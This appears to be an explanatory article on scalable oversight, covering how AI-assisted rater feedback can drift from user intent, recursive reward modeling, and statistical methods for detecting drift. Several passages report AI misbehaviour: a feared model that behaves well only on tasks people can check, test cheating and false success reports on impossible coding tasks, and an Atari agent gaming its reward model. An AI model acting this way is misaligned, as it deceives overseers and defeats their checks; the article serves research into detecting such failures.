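# Methods for Anchoring AI-Assisted Feedback to Unassisted Human Intent

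## What AI-assisted feedback is and how it can drift from the user's intent

AI-assisted feedback is a person's evaluation of an AI system's output, made with help from another AI. The help may be a critique that lists possible faults, a summary of a text too long to read in full, or a suggested rating. Developers use this feedback to measure a system's performance and to train it further. It is part of scalable oversight, a family of methods that let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge well alone. Jan Leike, who then co-led a safety team at OpenAI, told Filan in the 2023 interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that ordinary human feedback would stop working for more capable systems because it assumes that people understand in detail what the system is doing.

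Help of this kind is meant to change judgments, and it can change them in either direction. An assisted judgment is one that a person makes with AI help; an unassisted judgment is one that the same person, or a comparable person, makes without it. The user's intent is what the person whom the system serves wants, including what that person would say with enough time and information and no steering. If the help moves a judgment towards the user's intent, the change is a correction. If the help moves it away, the change is drift. Telling corrections from drift takes an anchor, an independent reference against which to check assisted judgments. (The word has nothing to do here with the psychological bias called anchoring.)

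An example in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) shows how AI-assisted feedback can drift from what a user wanted. A user asked a chatbot whether any studies had found bad effects of music on hormones. Two candidate replies made the same four numbered points, but one ended by asking whether the effects resembled something in a movie the user had seen, while the other added a generic introduction and conclusion. The user preferred the reply with the question, as did all three raters who worked alone. Three raters who also saw arguments written by the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6, including a remark that the movie question seemed out of place, all chose the other reply. The paper does not call this a reasoning error, because the raters could not see the earlier conversation.

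### How human judgments train a model

Reinforcement learning scores a system's outputs and trains the system to produce high-scoring behavior more often. Essays, emails and computer programs don't come with a score as video games do, so developers build a scoring system from human judgments. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the standard loop of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model generates candidate answers, people say which of two answers they prefer, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to score outputs. The reward model's scores then guide further training of the language model. Raters compare answers instead of grading them one by one because people assign numerical scores inconsistently, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains.

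The reward model turns a difference in scores into a probability. If x is the user's request and r(x, y) is the score of an answer y, then

P(a rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the two answers score 2 and 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a rater prefers the first answer. Training then lowers the Bradley-Terry loss, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as −log σ of the winner's score minus the loser's. If the rater did prefer the first answer, the loss is 0.31 and the scores move slightly further apart. If the rater preferred the second, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores hard the other way. A label that AI help has flipped is therefore worse than a missing label, since it teaches the reward model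 the opposite preference.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the related point that a preference label records one person's comparison under particular conditions, rather than measuring quality directly, and the reward model is trained to match that label. AI help is one such condition. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), developers working in fields without automatic checks rely mainly on preferences and on rubrics, which are lists of criteria against which someone marks an output. AI help can affect both.

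Training can amplify errors in the reward model because it optimizes for whatever scores well. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduced a result from Atari games in which an agent trained against a reward model that no longer received human feedback. The reward model's scores rose steadily while the agent's real game score collapsed. Labels are also few compared with the behavior they shape. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, about 50,000 comparisons supported roughly 300,000 training episodes, according to Leike's December 2022 post *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. A consistent slant in the comparisons carries over to every episode the reward model scores.

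### Recursive reward modeling

All of this assumes that the rater can tell a good output from a bad one. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, gave the example of a language model that writes an entire code base. A person reading the code will miss subtle bugs, as people do in human-written code. If a second model points to a suspect line and names an input on which it fails, the person only has to check that claim. The 2018 paper lists other outputs that people cannot judge unaided: machine code, a corporate network, a folded protein, and actions with delayed effects, such as releasing a new gene into an ecosystem.

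Leike and colleagues, then mostly at the AI company DeepMind, proposed addressing the problem with recursive reward modeling, in which each new AI learns from human judgments made with help from the previous AI.

1. The user judges outputs without help on tasks simple enough for that. Developers train a reward model on these judgments and use it to train a first agent, A₁.
2. A₁ helps the user judge the outputs of a second agent, A₂, on harder tasks. The assisted judgments train a new reward model, which trains A₂.
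3. At step k, the agent A₍ₖ₋₁₎ helps the user judge the outputs of Aₖ.

The help can be background information, summaries of large amounts of data, an analysis of Aₖ's internal workings, or solutions to smaller problems the user has split off. A judgment's level of assistance is the number of trained assistants it builds on. Judgments that train A₁ are at level 0, those for A₂ at level 1, and those for Aₖ at level k − 1.

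The paper's main example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Feedback is slow and expensive because the user would have to read the whole book. An assistant can summarize the plot and character development, check spelling and grammar, and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel because it concerns one aspect of the book and requires much less text. Most educated people could do any of them. The user can therefore train the assistant with ordinary reward modeling and then use its reports to judge novels.

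The recursion works only if judging is easier than producing at every step. The paper assumes this is true of many tasks and supports the assumption with an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, while checking a proposed trip is quick. Leike's 2022 post adds examples from sports, consumer products and the review of scientific papers. It also concedes that writing one's own signature is easier than verifying somebody else's, and that encrypting a picture is easier than working out what an encrypted file contains. A harder objection in the post is that an AI might predict the effects of a new drug without being able to explain them to anyone. People with an equally capable assistant could not then tell whether the drug was safe, and recursive reward modeling would fail on that task.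 Leike did not claim that the method would scale indefinitely, only far enough to supervise AI systems that do safety research.

The help also has to cover everything the user cares about. Leike and colleagues warned that if no one assesses some aspect of the output, the new agent may push that aspect in an arbitrary direction. For example, if an assistant reports only on a novel's plot, spelling and prose, the agent writing it gets no feedback on whether the ending suits the reader who asked for the book. Leike and colleagues suggested that one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation while another looks for what the division leaves out. The assistants would then help decide what counts, so the feedback can drift from the user's intent before the user has judged anything.

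They acknowledged that as k grows, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and relies more on other agents. The user's contribution becomes coarser or more abstract, and automated systems fill in the details once the user trusts them. The researchers left open whether errors accumulate along the way. Mistakes by A₍ₖ₋₁₎ might cause larger mistakes in the training of Aₖ, or developers might be able to make small mistakes die out, for instance by using several agents at once or by training agents to look for one another's errors. If the growth of errors is bounded and reward modeling yields agents that follow the user's intent, the argument for the whole chain resembles a proof by induction: the first agent is sound, and each sound agent helps to produce a sound successor. Without a bound, the second part of the argument is missing, and a small change at each level can compound over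 the levels.

Five years later, Leike still counted trust among the main difficulties. In the 2023 talk, he said that users soon reach a stage where it is hard to know when to trust the assistant, because it does work they cannot check directly. The 2022 post had sketched a safeguard in which people judge each piece of the assistant's work separately, then use that assistance to judge the larger output, so that people can in principle evaluate every part. This checks the assistant's help but does not show how the user would have judged without it.

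### Corrections, drift and errors that nobody sees

The difference between good and bad changes becomes precise once the question has only two answers. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, framed the problem of supervision in this form: which of two answers is better, whether a statement is true, whether an agent harmed someone in the course of a long task. A true answer exists, or something close to one, but no one has it to hand. For such a yes/no judgment, let

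- h be the unassisted judgment,
- a be the assisted judgment,
- g be the user's intent, the answer that the user would give with enough time and information and no steering.

When a and h differ, one is "yes" and the other "no", so exactly one of them matches g. If a matches, the change was a correction; if h matches, it was drift. Accuracy is the share of judgments that match g, and help raises it by one judgment for every correction and lowers it by one for every case of drift. Two equations follow, with every quantity a share of all judgments:

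disagreement rate = corrections + drift

accuracy gain = corrections − drift

Adding and subtracting them gives corrections = (disagreement + gain)/2 and drift = (disagreement − gain)/2.

Suppose AI help raises accuracy on 1,000 judgments from 75% to 85% and changes 200 of them. The net gain is 100 correct judgments, so 150 of the changes are corrections and 50 are drift.

| | a matches g | a does not match g | Total |
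|---|---|---|---|
| h matches g | 700 | 50 (drift) | 750 |
| h does not match g | 150 (corrections) | 100 (shared errors) | 250 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Comparing only a with h gives 800 agreements and 200 disagreements. Those counts fit the table, but they also fit a case in which help lowered accuracy from 85% to 75%, with 50 corrections and 150 cases of drift. Accuracy alone doesn't determine the amount of drift either, since a ten-point gain can come from 100 corrections and no drift, or from 250 corrections and 150 cases of drift.

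Comparing a and h does not reveal the 100 judgments in which both are wrong. These judgments do not count as drift, because the help changed nothing, but they still train the reward model in the wrong direction. There is reason to expect many of them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) collects findings that raters take assertive answers to be more factual than they are and prefer answers that agree with them, that automatic evaluators favor longer answers, and that human and AI judges share several such biases. When a rater who favors longer answers works with an assistant that also favors them, a and h agree and the bias goes unnoticed.

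The first equation holds only when there are two possible answers. With three or more, a and h can differ and both be wrong, so the disagreement rate can exceed corrections plus drift. The second equation holds for any number of answers, which makes it useful for interpreting experiments.

Shi and colleagues put 3,957 questions with safety-relevant content to 416 raters and took the most common answer of three raters on each question. They scored the results against reference answers, which they treated as correct. Raters working alone were right on 62.5% of the questions. With three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in front of them, each with a short rationale, they were right on 61.7%, so by this measure the help made almost no difference.

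The effect of help depended on whether the model, answering by itself, was right. On the 65.3% of questions that Sonnet got right, help raised the raters' accuracy by 7.3 points. On those it got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Weighted by the size of each group, this means raters went from wrong to right on at least about 4.8% of all questions and from right to wrong on at least about 5.6%, a net loss of less than one point. A second form of help, in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash split each question into smaller ones and answered most of them, raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, but accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The authors describe these as observational comparisons, so differences between the groups of raters may account for part of the effect.

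An earlier study from an overlapping team, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), also found that raters improved mostly by adopting good suggestions. It showed raters the two most likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions where that model was least confident, and their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were correct. Where they were wrong, it was 5.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance, so raters did not get reliably better at rejecting bad suggestions.

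### What a method for detecting drift needs

A useful detector of drift needs a reference judgment that the assistant has not influenced, and a rater who has seen the help cannot supply one by thinking again. Shi and colleagues describe a question about two replies to a writer who feared that streaming had changed the art. Gemini divided the comparison into small questions and filled in the answers, nearly all of which favored the same reply. The three assisted raters took between 57 and 347 seconds, against 27 to 80 seconds for raters working alone, and all three chose the reply that the reference answer rejected. The extra time and visible steps looked like independent thought, but the steps restated the model's own preference. In another case, raters judged whether a trading agent had deceived its manager. The assisted raters reported less confidence than the unassisted ones but still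 went along with the model's wrong verdict. An independent reference has to come from a person who did not see the help, from someone who knows the answer on other grounds, such as an expert, or from a flaw known in advance to be present.

The reference also has to cover the cases where drift happens, which are unevenly distributed. In the same experiment, candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions and raised it by more than 30 points on a set about bias and fairness. On detailed plans for an AI agent that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subdivided questions. Accuracy rose on safe plans, so an evaluator who checked only those would have reported an improvement. Even a random sample can miss rare drift. If assistance misleads raters in 1% of cases, a random sample of 100 judgments has about a 37% chance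 of including none of them. Coverage and independence are also hard to achieve together, because people can judge short and simple outputs without help, but developers use the assistant for long and technical ones, where an unassisted judgment may be little better than a guess.

Lastly, the detector must raise few false alarms. In the example with 1,000 judgments, a rule that treats every disagreement as drift flags 200 judgments and is wrong about 150 of them. Reverting the flagged judgments to the unassisted answers would also return accuracy to 75%. Ordinary human inconsistency can cause false alarms too. Leike's 2022 post put the agreement between two labelers on OpenAI's own tasks at around 70 to 80%, so two people without AI help differed on about 20 to 30% of the comparisons, at least as often as a and h differ in the example. Some of the variation may come from one person judging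 differently on different days, a possibility that *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* also notes. A disagreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without measuring how often unassisted judges disagree with one another.

Seven methods try to supply a reference of this kind, and they differ in which of the three requirements they give up:

- Spot checks have people judge a sample of outputs without help, or judge cases easy enough to need none, and compare the results with the assisted judgments.
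- On matters of opinion, where no answer key exists, researchers have one group label items with AI suggestions and another group label them without, and look for a shift between the two.
- Sandwiching tests assisted non-experts on tasks where the AI is better than they are but worse than experts, and leaves the final check to the experts.
- Varying what the assistant shows, from bare evidence to a full verdict, reveals which parts of the help lead raters to accept wrong conclusions.
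- Planted errors are flaws that someone puts into an output on purpose, so that the right verdict is known before the assisted evaluator begins.
- Consistency rules tie judgments at one level of assistance to judgments at lower levels, so that a departure between levels calls for an explanation.
- The power to overrule lets the user reject a conclusion that the assistance has produced, and so makes the user's own decision the last reference.

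## Spot checks against unassisted judges: book summaries and easy cases

The most direct way to look for drift is to have people judge some of the same outputs without help. OpenAI did something close to this in a project on summarizing novels, described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). The labelers, who were paid to write and judge summaries, needed over 12 hours on average to read one book. They therefore judged most summaries using shorter, model-written summaries of the book's parts, and the project paid people to read whole books only for the final test. The team, managed by Leike and Paul Christiano, saw this as a form of recursive reward modeling in which the summaries of the parts assist the labelers.

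### How the project summarized a book in layers

The models were versions of GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). The training books, mostly fiction, averaged over 100,000 words. A program cut up each book, and the model worked upwards from the pieces:

1. The program split the text, at paragraph or chapter breaks where it could, into pieces of about 600 tokens. An average book gave about 200 pieces.
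2. The model summarized each piece in at most 128 tokens.
3. The program joined 10 to 13 neighboring summaries, and the model summarized the joined text in at most 192 tokens. An average book had about 20 summaries in this second layer.
4. The program joined up to eight of those at a time and the model summarized them again, now in at most 384 tokens, until a single summary covered the book. Most books took four layers in all.

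At these limits, 120,000 tokens of a novel shrink to about 25,600 tokens in the first layer, 3,840 in the second and 384 in the last. With each piece, the model also received as many earlier summaries from the same layer as would fit, to give it some idea of the story so far.

Labelers first wrote sample summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of model summaries for the usual training with a reward model. In the bottom layer, labelers could compare a summary with the book's original text. In every higher layer, they saw only what the model had written one layer down, and were told to judge the summary against that input rather than the part of the book it covered. They also had to judge how good a summary was for its length, because earlier work had shown that people tend to prefer longer ones.

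### What people who had read the books thought

The final test used the 40 most popular books published in 2020 according to Goodreads, a book review site. Two labelers read each book, and each wrote a summary. They then rated the other labeler's summary and summaries by several models on a scale from 1 to 7. The reading alone took roughly 960 paid hours, at 12 hours a book.

The readers gave a 6 to more than 5% of the best model's summaries and a 5 to more than 15%. They sometimes gave human-written summaries the same scores, but on average they rated the model's summaries well below the human ones. Two readers of the same book agreed on which of two model summaries was better nearly 80% of the time.

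Full-book summaries received significantly lower scores than labelers had given on any of the separate layer tasks, which suggests drift. Each step looked acceptable to someone who saw only its input, but the final summary looked worse to someone who knew the book. Wu and colleagues found this unsurprising, since a full-book score reflects the errors of every layer. For example, if each layer keeps 90% of what matters in its input, a labeler at any layer sees a summary that is 90% complete, but four layers together keep only about 66%.

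The gap in scores doesn't measure drift, however. The two groups answered different questions, one about a page of text and the other about a book, and the published comparison is between averages. To measure drift, the same pair of top-layer summaries would have to be judged both by someone who had only the lower summaries and by someone who had read the book. The researchers considered a design closer to this, in which labelers would have judged each summary against the original passage, used the lower summaries only as an aid, and gone back to the book whenever the summaries were confusing or contradictory. They chose the simpler version because their models could take in too little text at once and the alternative would have complicated both the software and the labelers' task.

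In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the passage alone does not, and the model summarized it as a marriage proposal. A labeler comparing the summary with the passage could hardly object, and the proposal would pass to the layer above as fact. Omissions are even harder to catch. An early detail in a mystery may matter only 200 pages later, and resentment may build through small moments that don't individually deserve a place in a chapter summary. Every labeler can judge correctly and the final summary can still miss the point of the book. For example, the model's highest-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* starts with his election in 2008 and leaves out his childhood, marriage and time in the Senate, all of which the best human summary covers.

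The researchers described other ways errors grow from one layer of summaries to the next. Labelers agreed less when they worked from less coherent summaries, so the training signal got noisier in the upper layers. Each round of training also changed the lower summaries, so the upper layers kept receiving text unlike what they had trained on. The team did not measure this effect systematically, but generally found that more training on the bottom layer alone led to better-rated summaries one layer up.

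Training on all the layers brought no gain over training only on the first part of each book, meaning one second-layer summary and the pieces beneath it. The last large model trained on all layers was noticeably worse than the one before it, and the team could not explain why or rule out a bug. Labelers judging one layer at a time scored that model lower at every layer, and the researchers were convinced of the decline before any reader had finished a book. Judging in layers can therefore catch a model that gets worse at everything, but it took people who had read the whole book to reveal what gets lost between layers.

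### Checking only the easy cases

Few developers will pay for 960 hours of reading each time they want to check their raters, so one proposal is to compare assisted with unassisted judgments only where people judge well alone. In the book project, that means the short passages at the lowest level. Labelers took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it, so about 180 such checks take as long as reading one novel. One group of raters compares the summaries with the assistant's help, another compares them without it, and the evaluator counts how often the two groups differ.

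Easy cases also make the result easier to interpret, because unassisted raters are nearly always right on them. The assistance has almost nothing to correct, so nearly every change it causes is drift. Checks on these cases will quickly reveal an assistant that pushes raters towards longer answers on every kind of task or states falsehoods about plain facts.

A variant works on whole books. Because the project kept the summaries from every layer, a person who doubts a single fact in the final summary can trace it down through the layers to the passage it came from. This takes minutes and finds invented facts, but it can't find missing ones because the summary contains nothing to trace.

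The blind spot of easy checks is simple to state. If a share e of all judgments concerns easy cases, then

overall drift = e × (drift on easy cases) + (1 − e) × (drift on hard cases),

and checks on easy cases estimate only the first of the two drift rates. Suppose raters judge 10,000 outputs with help, of which 7,000 are easy and 3,000 hard. The help misleads them on none of the easy ones and on 10% of the hard ones. That makes 300 drifted judgments, or 3% of the total. An evaluator who rechecks all 7,000 easy outputs finds nothing wrong. A random sample of 300 from the whole batch would contain nine drifted judgments on average, and the chance of its containing none is about one in 10,000.

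There is reason to expect more drift on hard cases, which easy checks don't cover. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Their argument is about AI systems that do safety research, but it applies to any assistant that learns from human ratings. Training will have corrected such an assistant's faults on easy cases but may have left them on hard ones. Research on assistance has also tended to start with easy tasks. Leike, Wu and Yeh acknowledged this about OpenAI's study of model-written critiques, which used summaries that people needed only about ten minutes to evaluate.

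### Whether an assistant can tell which cases people check

Leike raised a more troubling possibility in his 2023 talk. He sorted tasks by how much assistance people need to judge them, counting unassisted judgment as level one rather than zero. He worried that an AI system will understand much better than its overseers which level a task is on. A system being trained on level-three tasks could then recognize a level-four task, where nobody can check its work, and behave badly. Checks on easy tasks would find no problem because the system would behave well on those.

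Leike did not know how overseers could work out the level of a task, which isn't always visible from the outside. For example, a language model may claim to have found a bug in a program and offer a test as proof. A person can run a simple test to check the claim, but judging a long and complicated one needs another assistant. Leike suggested that on each task, overseers would have some probability of evaluating the assistant itself, with further help, which amounts to random checks at every level of difficulty.

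Research since 2025 has found that language models already have part of what this worry requires. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, examined 60 models with linear probes. A linear probe computes a score from a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The probes' scores ranked American mathematics competition problems by difficulty much as human data did, with a rank correlation of about 0.88, where 1 would mean the same order. The signal was clearer in larger models, and in one small model it grew stronger during reinforcement learning.

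In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), probes read a model's activations before it began its answer. They predicted how hard people find a problem (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) better than how often the model itself would solve it (0.40 to 0.64). *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a probe trained on mathematical olympiad problems sorted new problems into clear levels of difficulty and placed school-level ones at the low end.

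These results cover mathematics and some programming, and are about how hard a problem is to solve, which may differ from how hard an answer is to judge. They also don't show that any model uses this information to behave differently where people can't check. But they do mean we can't rely on an assistant being unable to tell easy cases from hard ones.

### Whether behavior on easy cases predicts behavior on hard ones

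If good behavior on easy tasks reliably carried over to hard ones, the blind spot would matter little. In 2024, Leike described the main alternative to scalable oversight as training on tasks that people can supervise well and hoping the model generalizes to the rest. His evidence came from a related problem. In experiments at OpenAI, researchers trained a large model on labels from a smaller model, some of which were wrong. The larger model clearly outperformed the smaller one on a range of language tasks but barely did so on reward modeling. Leike took this as some evidence that ordinary human feedback will not scale to systems more capable than the people rating them, but he noted that this is an argument by analogy and that people differ from small models.

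*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) directly tests the step from easy to hard cases. The researchers trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones, using simple claims with known answers about which of two numbers is larger. They then applied it to harder material, along with several methods that use no labels. Earlier studies had reported good results for both approaches, but the researchers suspected that the test sets had been too clean, so they built sets with the kinds of problems found in real tasks.

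Methods can fail when another feature stands out more than the truth does. Most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt for a school mathematics problem mentioned that somebody agreed with one of the two proposed solutions. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. When the prompt asked whether each of a set of political statements was factually correct, nearly all the methods labeled the statements by political leaning instead.

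The easy-to-hard probe had one good result. The task was to rank harmless sequences of computer commands above malicious ones, after training on few or no malicious examples. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.87 on the larger of two Llama 3.1 models, and no other method got above 0.75. On the smaller model, the probe scored 0.67. The generalization largely failed when only the model size changed, and the evaluators could not have predicted this from the easy set. Canavan and colleagues concluded that no technique did well reliably on any of their challenges, which they could tell only because they had the answers. They warn that on a real task beyond human ability, the same failure could go unnoticed until it did serious damage.

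Large commercial models show a similar pattern, at least in extreme cases. Bowkis and colleagues collect developers' own figures on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case of hard ones, and Bowkis and colleagues say only that such behavior appears to get worse with difficulty. Still, an evaluator who sampled only tasks that the models could solve would have found a different rate of honesty.

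They also state the underlying obstacle, which is that nobody can check whether performance on an easy stand-in carries over to the real task without measuring performance on the real task, and the stand-in exists because nobody can do that. They see two ways forward, either a theory of generalization good enough to predict the outcome without measuring it or a better way of judging the hard task itself.

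Work on the first is at an early stage. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) extends Probably Approximately Correct learning, a standard framework in learning theory that asks how many examples a learner must see to do well on new examples of the same kind. The extension asks how many stand-in tasks a learner must do well on before it will do well on the others in the family. Its guarantees depend on assumptions that connect the stand-ins one can observe with those one can't. Collecting more easy checks therefore won't help, because no number of easy cases can establish how they relate to hard ones.

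None of these studies tested assisted people on matched easy and hard outputs, so they don't show how often an easy check misleads in practice. They do suggest not assuming that a clean result on easy cases will hold for hard ones.

### Correcting many assisted labels with a few unassisted ones

The alternative is to draw the sample at random from everything, hard cases included, and to use it for a correction as well as an alarm. Statisticians have a method for this. It goes by the name of prediction-powered inference, and Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. Let each assisted label a and each unassisted label h be 1 if the rater accepts an output and 0 if not. All outputs have an assisted label, and a small random sample has both. Then

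corrected estimate = mean of a over all outputs − mean of (a − h) over the double-labeled sample.

The first term is cheap and may be slanted. The second estimates the slant and removes it.

Suppose assisted raters accept 82% of 10,000 outputs. On a random sample of 500, they accept 83% and unassisted raters accept 76%, so the corrected estimate is 82 − 7 = 75%. If the two groups disagree on 55 of the 500, with assisted raters more lenient on 45 and stricter on 10, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. This is its typical distance from the rate unassisted raters would give on all such outputs. The 500 unassisted labels alone would give an estimate of 76% with a standard error of 1.9 points. Adding the 10,000 assisted labels therefore improves precision about as much as collecting 300 more unassisted labels would.

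The correction is valid only if the double-labeled outputs are a random sample of all outputs, which rules out checking only easy ones. In the example with 7,000 easy outputs, the gap on those outputs is zero, so sampling only from them gives a correction of zero and leaves the estimate as biased as before. A sample of whatever raters have time for isn't random either, because it will underrepresent long outputs. The two sets of labels should also come from the same period, because unassisted raters can improve with practice.

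The method estimates the average unassisted judgment, so if the help corrects people's mistakes, the formula subtracts those corrections along with the drift. It suits cases where unassisted raters are the standard, either because they judge well or because the question is one of opinion and the evaluator wants to know how far suggestions have shifted the answers. It also corrects only the average, so a developer who trains a reward model on the 10,000 labels learns how lenient they are overall, but not which of them to change.

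The savings in labor are smaller than one might hope. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out the most that any method of this kind can gain. Their subject was language models that act as judges, but the mathematics covers any cheap label, including those of poorly instructed crowdworkers, and so it covers assisted raters too. For yes/no labels, the best possible gain depends on the correlation ρ between the cheap label and the expensive one. A given number of expensive labels can become worth at most

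1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many, however many cheap labels there are. In the example above ρ is about 0.68, so the 500 unassisted labels could never be worth more than about 930, although the two kinds of rater agree on 89% of outputs.

High agreement is a poor guide to savings. If 90% of outputs are good and a judge accepts 90% of them at random, the judge agrees with the truth 82% of the time and has no overall bias, yet the labels contain no information and save nothing. Dorner and colleagues prove that uninformative labels like these can occur at every level of agreement from 50% up to, but not including, 100%.

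Their main result concerns the evaluation of the newest models. If the cheap judge agrees with the true verdict no more often than the evaluated model gets its task right, ρ² can't exceed one half. The gain is then at most a factor of two, so the judge saves at most half of the expensive labels. In tests on multiple-choice knowledge questions and a benchmark of chatbot conversations, the best possible gain was mostly below two, often well below. It went above two when top models judged a much weaker one. When the judge reported a probability instead of a yes or no, the gain improved but stayed below two for the strongest models.

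Drawing the sample separately from groups of similar outputs may help, though in their experiments it rarely brought the gain above a factor of two over ordinary sampling of the same kind. A bigger exception is tasks where judging is much easier than doing, which recursive reward modeling assumes. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit rises from two to four. The assisted labels therefore reduce the cost of a random sample most where assisted evaluation was already reliable, and reduce it little where the evaluator doubts that reliability.

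### How many checks it takes

Finding rare drift takes a sample of a few hundred, provided that the judges recognize drift when they see it. If 1% of assisted judgments have drifted, each random check misses with probability 0.99, and the chance that 300 checks all miss is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or about 5%. An evaluator who finds no drift in 300 checks can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. To say the same about a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

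The calculation assumes that unassisted judges notice every drifted judgment they check. If they notice only half, the chance of finding none in 300 checks rises to 22%. On hard outputs, they may notice fewer than half. The time required also depends on the material. At four minutes per short passage, 300 checks take 20 hours. If each check required reading a different novel, they would take 3,600 hours, or about 90 working weeks for one person.

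Telling drift from ordinary human inconsistency takes more checks. Suppose assisted and unassisted raters differ on 20% of outputs, and two unassisted raters on 15%. The evaluator wants at most a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference, which correspond to the factors 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

checks per group ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.20 − 0.15)² ≈ 900.

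The first group has 900 outputs, each with an assisted and an unassisted label, and the second has another 900, each with two unassisted labels. Together they require 2,700 unassisted judgments, or 180 hours of work on short passages. Detecting a smaller difference takes many more outputs, about 5,300 per group to distinguish a disagreement rate of 17% from one of 15%. A 15% baseline is also somewhat low, since the readers in the book project disagreed on about 20% of comparisons. Distinguishing 25% from 20% takes about 1,100 outputs per group.

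Even an exact comparison of disagreement rates can miss a systematic bias. Suppose unassisted raters choose the wrong one of two answers 8% of the time, at random. Two of them will then disagree on about 15% of pairs. If assisted raters also go wrong 8% of the time, but always in favor of the longer answer, they will disagree with unassisted raters on about 15% of pairs too. The disagreement rates would not reveal the bias, but a reward model trained on the assisted raters' labels would learn to favor length. Comparing how often each group picks the longer answer would reveal it. If the longer answer is better half the time, unassisted raters pick it in 50% of cases and assisted raters in 58%, and with 900 double-labeled pairs the standard error of that 8-point gap is only about 1.3 points. But the evaluator has to think of measuring this particular quantity, and a larger sample does not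 remove that requirement.

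## Labels on matters of opinion, with and without AI suggestions

Unassisted judgments are a weak reference on hard tasks but a much stronger one on questions with no expert answer. If a developer wants to know whether readers find a remark hostile, the measure is the readers' own reaction, which no specialist can overrule. Comparing labels from people who saw AI suggestions with labels from people who didn't shows how much the suggestions changed the labels, but without an answer key nobody can tell which changes are corrections and which are drift.

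### An experiment on conversations about the pandemic

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports the fullest experiment of this kind. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses before collecting data and hired 410 crowdworkers, who produced over 7,000 annotations. (The abstract in the conference proceedings gives 350 workers.) The workers read excerpts of about 600 characters from small-group conversations held in New York in 2022, in which people discussed the help they had found during the COVID-19 pandemic and how they had decided about vaccination. Community workers had drawn up a list of 20 themes, such as mistrust of the vaccine or a wish to get back to normal, and annotators ticked every theme that applied. Careful readers will differ on such a task. For example, a speaker who says her church gave her a place to talk may be describing trust in an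 organization or relief from stress.

Five people labeled each of 200 excerpts in each condition, and each person worked in only one:

- The control group saw no suggestions.
- A second group saw a list of suggested tags below the excerpt, which the researchers had generated with OpenAI's GPT-4.
- A third group saw the same list with a note that the tags came from AI.
- For a fourth group, the answer form already highlighted GPT-4's tags.

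Another group saw tags from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. The team also repeated the control and plain-list conditions on 200 excerpts from a similar project in Boston.

The suggestions saved no time. Workers spent 54 seconds on an excerpt without suggestions, 66 seconds with highlighted tags, and about 78 seconds with either list. Assisted workers also had to rate the suggestions, which may account for the difference. They reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as workers without suggestions. The failure rate across all conditions was 11.6%.

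To measure how far the labels had moved, the researchers calculated the share of GPT-4's suggested tags for each excerpt that the human crowd also applied. They averaged this share over the excerpts and repeated the calculation for stricter definitions of a crowd decision.

| Annotators who had to apply the tag | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
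| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. Unanimous agreement was most common when the form highlighted the tags in advance. Unassisted majorities left out 60% of GPT-4's tags, and by a rough calculation from the averages, assisted majorities accepted at least two thirds of those. When Llama made the suggestions, assisted majorities applied 65% of its tags.

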